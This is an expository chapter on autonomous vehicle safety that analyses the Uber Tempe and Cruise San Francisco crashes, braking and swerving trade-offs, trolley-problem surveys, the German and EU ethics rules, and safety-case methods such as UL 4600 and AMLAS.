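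Developers have other reasons to raise the threshold. Passengers feel every needless stop, while even a poor system may go a long time before it fails to detect a pedestrian. During testing, a company may also rely on a safety driver to step in when the system misses something, which makes false alarms seem like the more urgent problem.

Designers who combine sensors must still trade off missed obstacles against false alarms. Suppose two independent sensors each miss 1% of real obstacles and each raise a false alarm in 0.1% of empty scenes. If the car brakes only when both agree, false alarms fall to one in a million empty scenes, but misses rise to about 2%. If either sensor can trigger braking, misses fall to 0.01%, but false alarms double to about 0.2%.

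Better perception can reduce both errors at once. When NHTSA investigated unexpected hard braking by driverless taxis from Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, Cruise recalled the software on its whole US fleet. The updates included improvements to perception, prediction and planning. NHTSA closed the inquiry after the recall, relying partly on Cruise's own data showing fewer hard-braking incidents. Fewer hard stops are an improvement only if the car hasn't also started missing real obstacles, so a regulator needs figures for both hard stops and missed obstacles.

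### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 44 mph with a safety driver at the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents, obtained the car's data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), lists how the software classified the woman and where it expected her to go.

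| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
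| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier movement and treated her as a new object. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not planned for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Such crossings were foreseeable, since Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and its safety drivers told investigators that they occasionally met people crossing mid-block.

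A lower braking threshold would have made little difference during most of this time, because the software didn't predict that she would be in the car's path. When it did predict this, by 1.2 seconds before impact, only an emergency stop could have prevented the collision. Uber had defined an emergency as a situation that needed braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that increased faster than 5 m/s² per second.

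In an emergency, Uber's software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The safety driver could take over during this second but received no alert when it began. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because false alarms could cause extreme manoeuvres.

When the second ended, the car was 0.2 seconds from the woman. The software would then brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this could prevent the collision entirely. Braking couldn't, so the car sounded an alert and began a plan to slow gradually. It was travelling at 39 mph just before it hit her.

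#### What the delay cost

The car had about 22 metres left when the delay began. By a rough estimate from NTSB's figures, braking immediately within Uber's limits would have cut the impact speed to between 30 and 35 mph, ignoring any lag in the brakes. Much of that remaining speed was due to the limit on how quickly braking could build up. With the limit Uber adopted after the crash, 20 m/s² per second, the same method gives an impact speed of about 22 mph.

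For that one second, Uber had in effect raised the braking threshold to 100%. The delay applied only in emergencies, when the car had the least time to spare. Waiting for better information is sensible when an obstacle is five seconds away, because the car can still stop afterwards.

Uber's other choices also exchanged one risk for another.

| Choice | Risk it reduced | Risk it increased |
| --- | --- | --- |
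| Suppress braking for a second | A needless emergency stop, which endangers the car's occupants and traffic behind | Hitting a real person at higher speed |
| Brake fully only if this prevents the collision | Hard braking that cannot avoid the crash | A more severe injury to the person ahead |
| Switch off Volvo's own emergency braking | Radar interference and conflicting brake commands | A missed hazard with no automatic backup |
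| Rely on a safety driver in emergencies | Extreme manoeuvres after a software error | A crash while the driver is distracted |

Volvo simulated how its factory system would have responded, using 20 variations of the woman's movement. The system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Braking often prevented the crash without stopping the car completely, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but when Thatcham Research, a British research organisation, repeated the scenario on a test track with a dummy, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

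The safety driver was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked up about a second before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor safety culture, the pedestrian's decision to cross there and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors. It also blamed Uber for failing to guard against complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to automation that usually works. A few months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one, which allowed it to run more test cars.

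Uber had some reason to worry about needless braking. In the 18 months before the crash, its self-driving test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. Some of these may have followed needless braking, although cars also get hit from behind while waiting at lights.

After the crash, Uber removed the delay, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a collision, kept each object's history when the system reclassified it, and restored Volvo's emergency braking. It reported no increase in false alarms. But it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, and the braking distance from 25 mph is less than a third of that from 45 mph. Uber's result doesn't establish that removing the delay at 45 mph would cause no more needless stops.

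### Braking or swerving

Braking keeps the car in its own lane and makes a collision less severe even if it fails to prevent it. Swerving can avoid the collision but takes the car into space that someone else may be using.

To compare braking with swerving, suppose a car can brake at 7 m/s² or accelerate sideways at 5 m/s², and must move 2 metres sideways to clear an obstacle. At speed v, it needs v²/14 metres to stop. Swerving takes √(2 × 2/5), or about 0.9 seconds, so it needs about 0.9v metres.

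| Speed | Distance to stop | Distance to swerve clear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 km/h | 5 m | 7 m |
| 50 km/h | 14 m | 12 m |
| 100 km/h | 55 m | 25 m |

Swerving takes less distance than braking above about 45 km/h. But when the car clears the obstacle, it is still moving sideways at about 4.5 m/s and needs roughly another 2 metres sideways to straighten out, so it uses most of the next lane.

A failed swerve also leads to a faster impact than failed braking. At 60 km/h with 16 metres to the obstacle, the swerve just succeeds, while braking ends in an impact at about 26 km/h. With 12 metres, the car has moved only 1.3 metres sideways when it reaches the obstacle, and its corner hits at close to 60 km/h. Braking would have reduced the impact speed to about 38 km/h. The car can brake while swerving, but both use the same tyre grip, which leaves little for braking on a wet road.

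Uncertainty about whether the obstacle is real favours braking over swerving. In the 16-metre case, suppose the 26 km/h impact has an expected harm of 0.1 and a needless stop has the usual 0.002. Suppose also that there is a 2% chance of an undetected cyclist in the next lane, who would suffer an expected harm of 0.5 if the car swerved. Swerving then has an expected harm of 0.01 whether or not the obstacle is real. Braking has an expected harm of about 0.1p + 0.002, where p is the probability that the obstacle is real, so the car should brake if p is below about 8% and swerve if it is higher.

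Swerving also depends more than braking on predicting where the other person will go. In Tempe, 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer to the right of what it had classified as a stationary object. The woman was walking from left to right, so the plan would have moved the car the way she was heading. The car could no longer carry out the plan 0.3 seconds later.

In another incident involving Uber's fleet, a safety driver steered away from an oncoming vehicle that had entered the test car's lane, and hit a parked car. This was probably a good exchange, but it would have been a bad one if someone had been getting out of the parked car. (The choice between certain victims belongs to the debate about unavoidable collisions.)

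### When stopping is dangerous

When a self-driving car can't continue, it seeks a stable stop called the mitigated risk condition. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that this need not be the safest option available. A car could meet the definition while blocking a fire station's exit or stopped in a motorway lane just beyond the brow of a hill.

By the summer of 2023, Cruise's stopped taxis had blocked streets in San Francisco and interfered with emergency crews, bringing the company into conflict with city authorities. Koopman suggests that this criticism may have encouraged designers to make the cars clear the road quickly. But if a car has just hit someone, moving can be much worse than blocking a lane.

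The formula for braking also applies to the decision whether to stay stopped. Suppose waiting two minutes in a city street has a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing a serious injury, perhaps by delaying an ambulance, and moving with a person trapped underneath has a 90% chance of causing one. The car should stay still if the probability that someone is trapped exceeds 0.0005/0.9005, or about 1 in 1,800. In an unlit motorway lane, where waiting might have a 5% chance of causing a serious injury, the threshold is about 1 in 19. After a collision with a pedestrian who has disappeared from the sensors, the probability that someone is trapped could easily exceed both thresholds.

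### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a car threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise taxi with nobody inside. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her along the road. In January 2024, Cruise published a law firm's investigation and a redacted review by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The account below comes mainly from the version of the review that Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator, and from Koopman's reconstruction.

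The pedestrian was crossing against the signal. As she passed through the taxi's lane, the taxi accelerated from about 5 to 13 mph, because it predicted that she would leave the lane before it arrived. Koopman thinks accelerating may have broken a California law that requires drivers to take care and slow down for people in crosswalks. She then stopped in the next lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way, and a human-driven Nissan hit her. The taxi's software had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it checked only for conflicts with the taxi's own path.

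The Nissan carried her forward and threw her into the taxi's lane 0.78 seconds before the taxi reached her. Exponent calculates that the taxi could have avoided her completely if it had sent the command to brake at that moment. The taxi sent the command about half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph. Exponent concludes that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. It also says the collision might have been unavoidable even if the taxi had reacted when the Nissan hit her, but this is hard to reconcile with its own calculation, since the Nissan hit her two seconds before the last moment to brake.

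The taxi ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over. It dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph, until its software detected wheel slip and stopped it. Koopman notes that it might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

#### Why the taxi moved

According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the taxi's software decided whether to pull over or stay put after a collision based on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In this case, the software misjudged the pedestrian's position, partly because the car's own body hid her from the lidar, and recorded a side impact. The taxi therefore pulled over, when a correct reading would have led to an emergency stop.

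The taxi was already in the outermost lane, where it was supposed to finish pulling over. But someone had mislabelled the lane's edge on the digital map, so the software looked for another place to stop.

Unstable classification, a central problem in Tempe, didn't cause the pullover. When choosing its response, the software treated every object other than a vehicle as a possible pedestrian, a sensible precaution that didn't help when it had the wrong location for the woman. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them without identifying them.

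Exponent acknowledges that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating. The taxi therefore arguably met the standard of a reasonable driver in the first collision but clearly failed it in the second. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present the most favourable picture for Cruise, which was trying to regain regulators' trust, but even in that picture the taxi caused the dragging.

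### A rule for after a crash

Cruise's rule made the response depend on the type of collision, so one wrong diagnosis was enough to set the car moving. A safer rule would keep the car still unless it had evidence that moving was safe. The first four parts below broadly follow Koopman's recommendations, and the last covers cases where waiting is itself dangerous:

1. Treat any contact as a possible injury, and assume that a person who disappears from the sensors close to the car is still there.
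2. Stay still until the position of everyone nearby is clear, including anyone who may be under the car.
3. Wait for a remote operator or someone at the scene to approve the first movement.
4. Have the operator call the emergency services immediately.
5. List the exceptions, such as a fire or a level crossing, and say how slowly the car may move and what resistance must make it stop.

In San Francisco, remote staff had video and sound from the taxi within about five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. If the taxi had waited briefly before moving, they could probably have stopped it. A bystander called the emergency services, and there is no sign that Cruise or its contractors did. When the crews arrived, they had to ask the remote staff to keep the taxi where it was.

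Waiting after a contact disrupts traffic fairly little. If a fleet drives 10 million miles a year, has some kind of contact every 50,000 miles and waits five minutes each time, it would block a lane for about 17 hours a year. Cruise estimated that the fault in its cars could lead to another collision with a risk of serious injury every 10 million to 100 million miles, so a fleet of this size with that fault would face one every one to ten years. Most people would probably accept the blocked lanes to avoid that risk, but that could change if the cars often stopped in front of ambulances or if operators took an hour to answer.

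A rule that depends on a remote operator also has to specify what the car does if the connection is lost. The car could stay where it is indefinitely, which would be right if someone is trapped underneath, but it might then block access to a hospital after hitting only a traffic cone. Giving emergency crews at the scene a way to move or release the car would reduce this problem, because they can check whether anyone is underneath.

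California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, and the company halted its driverless fleet two days later. In November it recalled the collision-detection software on 950 vehicles. Cruise said the updated software would have kept the taxi stationary in the October crash. The update corrects the response to a pedestrian low on the ground in front of the car, but it does not require the car to account for everyone before moving.

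## Collisions that cannot be avoided

Earlier braking would have prevented or softened the collisions in Tempe and San Francisco. Much of the public debate about self-driving vehicles concerns a rarer case, in which the car cannot avoid killing someone and can only affect who dies.

### The trolley and the tunnel

These cases come from the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway tram is about to kill several people and someone can divert it onto a track where it will kill only one. Jason Millar adapted the idea for self-driving cars in 2014. In his tunnel problem, your car is approaching a narrow tunnel on a mountain road when a child runs out, trips and blocks the entrance. The car can continue and kill the child, or swerve into the wall and kill you. Millar asked what the car should do and who should decide.

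The tunnel problem assumes that the outcomes are certain, so each option kills one person and spares the other. It also assumes that the car has identified the possible victims and can carry out either option exactly, although it can't slow down enough to save the child.

When the vehicle cannot identify the shape ahead with certainty, the better choice can depend on how likely the shape is to be a child, as in the earlier comparison of braking and swerving.

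### What people want from other people's cars

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015; published in *Science* in 2016) reports six online surveys of US residents about cars that could sacrifice their occupants to save pedestrians. In the first survey, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, only 23% approved of sacrificing a passenger to save one pedestrian, but approval rose with the number of lives saved.

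Participants were less willing to buy such a car. When they imagined riding with a relative, their median likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice them both was 19 on a 100-point scale. It was 50 for a car that would protect its passengers even if that meant killing 10 or 20 pedestrians. Bonnefon and his co-authors call this a social dilemma, because people want others to ride in cars that minimise deaths but would themselves rather ride in one that protects its passengers.

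A government could require every car to minimise deaths, but most participants disliked this idea too. Their median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such a rule and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that the rule could delay a safer technology and so cause more deaths than it prevents.

A small loss of buyers would be enough to cancel the benefit of a rule requiring self-driving cars to minimise deaths. Suppose a region would have 100 deaths a year if humans did all the driving, 20 if protective cars did, and 18 if cars that minimise deaths did. If protective cars do 60% of the driving and humans do the rest, 52 people die each year. If the rule reduces the self-driving share to 58%, slightly more than 52 die.

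The surveys are weak evidence about the size of that loss. Participants judged a product that nobody could buy, and the researchers acknowledge that public opinion may change. Also, people who hail a driverless taxi don't choose its software, as a car buyer might.

### The Moral Machine

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan later worked on the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decided whom a self-driving car should kill. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

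Each session had 13 dilemmas. In each one, the car could stay on course or swerve, killing one group of up to five characters and sparing another. The website varied nine factors:

- whether the characters were humans or pets
- how many there were
- their age
- their sex
- their physical fitness
- their social status
- whether they were passengers or pedestrians
- whether the pedestrians were crossing legally
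- whether the car had to swerve to spare them

Users most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old. They were 49 percentage points more likely to spare younger characters than older ones, or roughly 75% against 25%. They only weakly preferred to spare pedestrians over passengers. They also tended to spare executives over homeless people and athletes over overweight people.

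The researchers then grouped 130 countries into three clusters by their users' preferences. The Western cluster covers North America and much of Europe, the Eastern cluster includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster includes Latin America and France. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Users from countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally.

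The users chose to take part, and Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat the data as conclusive evidence of what societies want. The national differences match those in other cultural surveys, which suggests that the answers weren't random but doesn't show that the sample was representative.

Another problem is that users had to pick one of two outcomes, so someone who thought a car should ignore age could not say so in a single dilemma. A user might spare the child when forced to choose without wanting manufacturers to program cars to consider age.

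### Why the answers make a poor specification

Nobody knows how often real drivers face such dilemmas. Awad and colleagues point out that drivers who die can't report a dilemma, and survivors may not realize they faced one. They argue that societies should agree on rules no matter how rare these cases are.

But the rarity of dilemmas matters if the software can falsely detect one. Suppose a genuine dilemma occurs once in a billion kilometres and the software falsely detects one every ten million, which makes 100 false detections for each genuine dilemma. If the car responds to each detection by driving into a wall, with a 10% chance of killing its occupant, the false detections kill about ten people for every genuine dilemma, and few genuine dilemmas would involve enough people for the response to save that many lives.

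*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) summarises another objection from Nyholm and Smids that driving involves uncertain outcomes and a continuous series of choices, rather than one sudden choice between two options. For example, a car could have approached Millar's tunnel more slowly. Awad and colleagues concede that the certainty in their scenarios is "technologically unrealistic" but say they needed it to keep the experiment manageable.

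Sensors also can't detect many of the facts given in the dilemmas. Uber's software in Tempe never recognised the woman as a pedestrian, and the Munich planner can't count the passengers in a bus. A camera might estimate a person's age, but it can't reliably distinguish a doctor from a criminal, both of whom were characters on the website.

Even if a car had perfect sensors, a preference would not be right just because it was popular. If popularity were enough, a car should spare an executive and hit a homeless person, and it should change its priorities when it crosses from Germany, in the Western cluster of countries, into France, in the Southern one. Awad and colleagues don't claim that policymakers should follow the public on these points, but they predict a strong backlash the first time a car sacrifices a child, and they expect governments that give children no special status to struggle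 to explain why.

### Why the question remains

Even if a specification leaves out trolley cases, its designers still have to choose who bears the risk. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* argues that decisions about emergency braking, following distances and passing cyclists are also moral choices, and that they matter more than occasional dilemmas.

Bonnefon and colleagues give the example of a car that could avoid a motorcycle by swerving into a wall, because its passenger is more likely to survive than the rider. Suppose the rider would have a 40% chance of dying and the passenger 5%. A planner that minimises total risk swerves into the wall. A planner that gives the passenger's risk more than eight times as much weight as the rider's hits the motorcycle. In both cases, the weighting determines the choice without a separate rule about motorcycles or sacrifice.

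The choice of principle may affect who dies more than how many die. *Towards common ethical and safe 'behaviour' standards for automated vehicles* (Papadimitriou, Farah and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulation by Mordue and colleagues that compared four approaches, including egoism, utilitarianism and the Moral Machine's preferences. The last two led to fewer deaths, but the totals were comparable across all four. The mix of victims varied significantly. Similarly, in the Munich results, the selfish and ethical planners caused almost the same total harm but distributed it very differently.

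*The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) defends the dilemma studies by arguing that they let policy debates start before the technology was ready. This is a good reason to have done them, but their results are hard to use in a planner. Knowing that most people would sacrifice one person to save ten doesn't help an engineer decide how much risk the car may impose on a cyclist to save a passenger 20 seconds.

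Some recent research addresses questions closer to those engineers face. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) covers ordinary driving, and Tolksdorf and colleagues cite a 2025 international survey on how people would distribute risk.

### The German rules

Germany's transport minister appointed a commission in 2016 to draw up ethical guidelines. Its 14 members included a former constitutional judge, a bishop, and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. The Ethics Commission's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) contains 20 rules, and several of them concern unavoidable collisions:

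- Rule 5 requires designs that keep dilemmas from arising, including defensive driving.
- Rule 7 puts human life above animals and property.
- Rule 8 holds that nobody can standardise a choice between one life and another, or program it in a way that is beyond ethical question.
- Rule 9 bans distinctions based on age, sex, or physical or mental constitution. It also bans offsetting victims against one another, but says that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".

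Even Rule 7 can be hard to apply, because damage to property might also injure people. The commission gives the examples of an oil spill from a tanker and a power cut across a whole city region. It kept the rule because the rule is technically feasible and should reduce harm in most cases.

Rule 9's two provisions on the number of victims seem to conflict. The Ethics Commission reconciles them by distinguishing a decision about known victims from a policy that engineers set in advance. It compares the policy to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but is in everyone's interest beforehand because nobody knows who they will be. Programming to minimise the number of victims could be justified in the same way, provided it reduces every road user's risk "in equal measure".

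A decision about known victims is closer to shooting down a hijacked airliner, which a German law would have allowed the air force to do. The Federal Constitutional Court struck down that law in 2006 because it treated innocent passengers as instruments for saving others. The commission couldn't agree on what a car should do when several people are already in imminent danger and it can save only some of them.

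In 2021, Germany passed a law on autonomous driving. According to the Library of Congress (2021), section 1e(2) requires an accident-avoidance system that gives the highest priority to human life when damage is unavoidable. If injury to human life is unavoidable too, the system must not weigh people by personal characteristics such as age, sex, or physical or mental condition.

This clause adopts the commission's ban on using personal traits but doesn't settle whether a car may consider the number of victims. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, refers to the law's "(non-)regulation" of moral dilemmas. The German Federal Ministry of Transport calls the law an interim solution until international rules take effect.

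### The European expert group

*Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy et al., 2020), an expert group's report for the European Commission, makes 20 recommendations on road safety, data, fairness and responsibility. Bonnefon, who had studied the social dilemma, chaired the group, but it didn't propose a list of whom to spare in an unavoidable collision.

The fifth recommendation concerns road users who suffer more than their share of harm. If cyclists account for 5% of the time people spend on the road but 15% of deaths, a regulator could require cars to slow down near them or give them more room. Such rules may shift some risk to other groups, as long as the total harm to those groups does not rise above its current level.

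The sixth recommendation treats dilemmas as "a limit case of risk management". The expert group would accept a car's behaviour in a dilemma by default if the car had followed the group's principles throughout the lead-up to the crash and no reasonable earlier action would have prevented the dilemma. In Millar's tunnel case, an investigator would therefore ask why the car was going too fast to stop.

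This is a better question for most crashes, but it doesn't entirely avoid the choice of victims. The group warns that it may be unethical and illegal for a car to actively decide to hit a specific person. The group would rather the car's behaviour emerge "organically" from how the car distributes risk. But a planner that distributes risk still steers towards someone, and the weights an engineer set months earlier help determine whom. The group wants the public to discuss the implications, and asks manufacturers and governments to reassure people who fear that developers have programmed cars to choose victims by secret criteria.

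### Age and numbers in one case

Suppose a car can't stop in time. Two 80-year-olds are in its lane, an 8-year-old is in the only space it could swerve into, and anyone it hits will die.

The ban on using personal traits means the car can't spare the child because it is young. If the car only minimised deaths, it would swerve and kill the child. But the child is in no danger until the car swerves, so the Ethics Commission's ban on offsetting victims would keep the car in its lane. The clause in the German law bans only the use of age and other personal traits, so on its own it seems to permit either choice.

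The commission might still allow the car to swerve as part of a general policy that lowers everyone's risk. Suppose every such dilemma involves a pair of people and one person alone, and either is equally likely to be in the car's lane. A car that always stays in its lane kills 1.5 people on average, and each person has a 50% risk of being killed. A car that always hits the smaller group kills one person, which lowers the pair's risk to zero but raises the lone person's to 100%.

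For someone who is equally likely to be any of the three people, the second policy lowers the risk from 50% to 33%. But anyone who is alone in more than half of these encounters is worse off, which probably includes many people who live by themselves. The policy saves lives overall but doesn't reduce everyone's risk equally. A strict reading of the commission's condition would rule out almost any program that chooses between groups.

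Like the Munich planner, a car that follows the ban on using personal traits can't give frail people extra protection. If the case instead had one person on each side, an 80-year-old might have a 60% chance of serious injury if hit and a 30-year-old a 30% chance. Hitting the 30-year-old would halve the expected number of serious injuries, but the car would have to use age to calculate that.

The expert group allows cars to be more cautious around young children and wheelchair users, since slowing down early is different from choosing a victim. But it admits that it is hard to identify exactly when ordinary risk management becomes a dilemma. A car in Germany might give a child extra room from 50 metres away but have to ignore the child's age at 5 metres. Engineers would have to choose the distance at which the rule changes.

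### Letting the owner choose

Millar compared the tunnel problem to a decision about end-of-life care and argued that designers have no authority to make that decision for the passenger. In a reader poll by the Open Roboethics Initiative, 44% said the passenger should decide, 33% said lawmakers should, and 12% said the designer or manufacturer should. The Ethics Commission raised a related worry that programming a car to sacrifice someone takes away that person's own decision about whether to risk their life.

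This argument supports a choice about one's own life, but a setting that protects the owner also affects the child in the tunnel, who never agreed to it. Letting owners choose this setting also recreates the social dilemma. Suppose everyone both rides and walks, and each person's yearly risk of death is 1 in a million as an occupant and 3 in a million as a pedestrian if all cars protect their occupants. If all cars minimise deaths instead, the occupant risk rises to 2 in a million and the pedestrian risk falls to 1 in a million, so everyone's total risk drops from 4 in a million to 3. But each owner can lower their own risk by choosing the protective setting, because the extra danger falls on other people. If all owners do this, everyone's total risk returns to 4 in a million.

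Bonnefon and colleagues also ask whether a buyer who knowingly chose a setting would be to blame for the result. The buyer seems more blameworthy than a driver who swerves by reflex, because the buyer had time to think. The European Union's 2022 rules against ranking people outside the vehicle below those inside would probably prohibit a setting that favors occupants anyway.

A one-way setting would avoid most of these problems. The law would fix a minimum level of protection for people outside the car, and owners could use the setting only to accept more risk themselves. Someone travelling alone could set the car to hit the wall. The setting would have to switch off when anyone else was in the car, because the owner can't accept that risk on their passengers' behalf.

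## Safety cases and tests before deployment

However they distribute risk, developers have to show before a vehicle goes into service that it will behave as intended. They do this with a safety case, which the UN regulations of June 2026 require. Tests supply much of the evidence, but they cover only selected situations, so the safety case also has to explain why those situations are enough.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and assumptions

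Menon and Alexander describe the usual structure of a safety case in *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles*. A safety case contains claims about the system, for example that engineers have identified all the hazards. Each claim comes with evidence and an argument for why that evidence is sufficient. Engineers break large claims into smaller ones until each is specific enough for a test result, a calculation or a record to support it.

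The safety case also depends on assumptions. For instance, the claim that a taxi stops in time may depend on its tyres having a certain amount of grip. If the roads are more slippery than assumed, the brake tests are still accurate but no longer support the claim.

Birch and colleagues argue that developing an ADS in compliance with a particular standard is not enough to show that it is safe, because the standards leave developers to justify the remaining risk. They propose grouping the claims in a safety case under four themes: why the requirements are the right ones, whether the system meets them, how engineers did the safety work, and the environment in which they did it. The semantic gap falls under the first theme, and a safety case can be strong on the other three without closing it.

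### "The vehicle protects pedestrians at crossings"

In the following invented example, a developer breaks down this claim for a taxi that drives at up to 50 km/h in a mapped part of a city.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Intention that could get lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The hazard analysis covers the ways the taxi could injure someone at a crossing | List of hazards, compared with crash records | The taxi shouldn't stop where it hides a pedestrian from the driver in the next lane |
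| The taxi detects pedestrians from 40 metres away | Results on labelled recordings | "Pedestrians" includes people in wheelchairs and on scooters |
| The taxi gives way to people who are about to cross | Simulations and track tests | It should also give way to someone who hesitates, or crosses just outside the painted lines |
| The taxi stops before the crossing | Brake tests on wet and dry roads | It shouldn't stop so late that people jump back |
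| The taxi stays still after hitting someone | Tests with simulated collisions | This applies even if the software misjudges what it hit |

The detection claim needs a number. Suppose the developer allows the taxi to miss one pedestrian in 10,000, and it misses nobody in 30,000 independent recorded encounters. That is just enough to support the claim with 95% confidence, because a test with no failures in n attempts supports a failure rate below about 3/n. (The mileage calculation below uses the same formula.)

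If just 150 of those encounters involved wheelchair users, the evidence supports only a miss rate below 2% for them, and 2% is 200 times the permitted rate. The overall claim would still pass, so a reviewer would have to ask about wheelchair users specifically to discover how little of the evidence covers them.

The claim is also limited to crossings, so even a sound case for it would not have covered the woman in Tempe, who was crossing elsewhere. Uber's designers had not planned for people doing that.

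### UL 4600 and AMLAS

In April 2020 the American safety organisation UL published UL 4600, a standard for the safety cases of autonomous products, including driverless vehicles. It lists topics that a case should address, along with hazards and mistakes that developers might overlook. A developer can leave out many of the items but has to justify doing so. The standard sets no maximum crash rate and doesn't prescribe particular tests.

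UL 4600 also requires independent assessment and calls for safety performance indicators, which measure whether the claims in the case remain true. For the crossing, an indicator could count how often the taxi detects a pedestrian later than the case assumes. Too many late detections would show that this assumption is false, even if nobody has been hurt. The standard's long lists make oversights less likely, but they can't include a hazard nobody has thought of, and a complete case may still contain weak evidence.

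Researchers at the University of York developed a more specific method for components that use machine learning. They call it AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. It has six stages, shown here for the network that detects pedestrians:

1. Establish what the vehicle's safety requirements demand of the network, such as detecting people from 40 metres away.
2. Turn this into measurable requirements, such as the maximum miss rate.
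3. Specify and collect the data, with separate sets for training, development tests and final verification.
4. Train the network and justify the choices made in doing so.
5. Verify the network on data that its developers haven't used.
6. Install it in the vehicle and check that it still meets the requirements with the real cameras and computer.

Each stage of AMLAS produces evidence and part of the safety argument. But AMLAS, like ISO/PAS 8800, starts from safety requirements written by other engineers and won't fill gaps in them, such as a failure to mention scooter riders.

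A good score for the network also isn't enough to make the vehicle safe. In *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (2024), a report on a seminar of engineers and researchers, Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues call a "safety metric" for machine learning a contradiction, because safety is a property of the whole system. A network that misses one pedestrian in 10,000 might be adequate in a slow shuttle with a second detection system, but not in a fast car that relies on cameras alone. Troubitsyna and colleagues want developers to tie measurements to specific requirements instead. They also note that companies treat training data as a competitive advantage, which makes their models harder to evaluate.

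### Finding the intention with reflective equilibrium

A safety case can't show that a vehicle meets an intention nobody has stated. Burton and colleagues propose uncovering such intentions with reflective equilibrium, a method the philosopher John Rawls made prominent. In this method, people compare their judgements about particular cases with their general principles and other beliefs, then revise any of these until they fit together acceptably.

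Engineers would use simulation to find scenarios at the edge of what people expect, such as those in which harm is likely whatever the self-driving car does. A team with technical knowledge and experience of city driving would judge what the car should do in each one, given what is feasible. These scenarios would then serve as reference situations that help define acceptable behaviour.

For example, a team might start with the rule that the taxi waits for anyone standing at a crossing. The team then considers two people chatting beside the crossing for ten minutes, and decides that the taxi may creep past anyone who hasn't moved for five seconds. Next, it considers a blind person who stands still to listen for traffic. The team thinks the taxi should wait for this person, so it revises the rule again. If the team can't find an acceptable rule, Burton and colleagues would let it restrict where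 the taxi operates, change the design or accept more risk.

They would use the same method to accept the finished safety case, with representatives of as many affected groups as possible. They warn that the process needs practical limits and, ideally, oversight by a regulator. They also want judges who wouldn't gain personally from any particular specification, but nearly everyone is sometimes a pedestrian, and the people with most at stake often know most about the danger. Agreement also doesn't make a judgement right. A team with no blind members might never think of the blind pedestrian and could agree on the five-second rule.

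Burton and colleagues expect the first version of a safety case to be partly wrong, so they suggest checking its assumptions against data from vehicles in use and updating it as needed. If the team assumed that one person in 100 stands still before crossing and recordings show that one in 20 does, the team would need to re-examine the evidence for the five-second rule. Burton and colleagues describe these proposals as largely aspirational. Troubitsyna and colleagues support automatic updates because software changes often, but they found disagreement about whether a safety case is mainly a model for computers to evaluate or a document for people to read.

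### Recording the trade-offs in an ethics assurance case

Menon and Alexander propose a separate ethics assurance case that records how a developer distributes risk. They propose this because several designs can pass the British test of reducing risk "as low as reasonably practicable" while exposing different people to danger, and developers often choose between them without writing down the ethical reasons.

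Their template has four principles, adapted from British defence standards:

- The developer defines the ethical requirements.
- Engineers preserve the intent of those requirements as they turn them into detailed ones.
- Evidence shows that the vehicle satisfies them.
- The vehicle stays safe in use, and the developer finds and corrects any new behaviour that conflicts with them.

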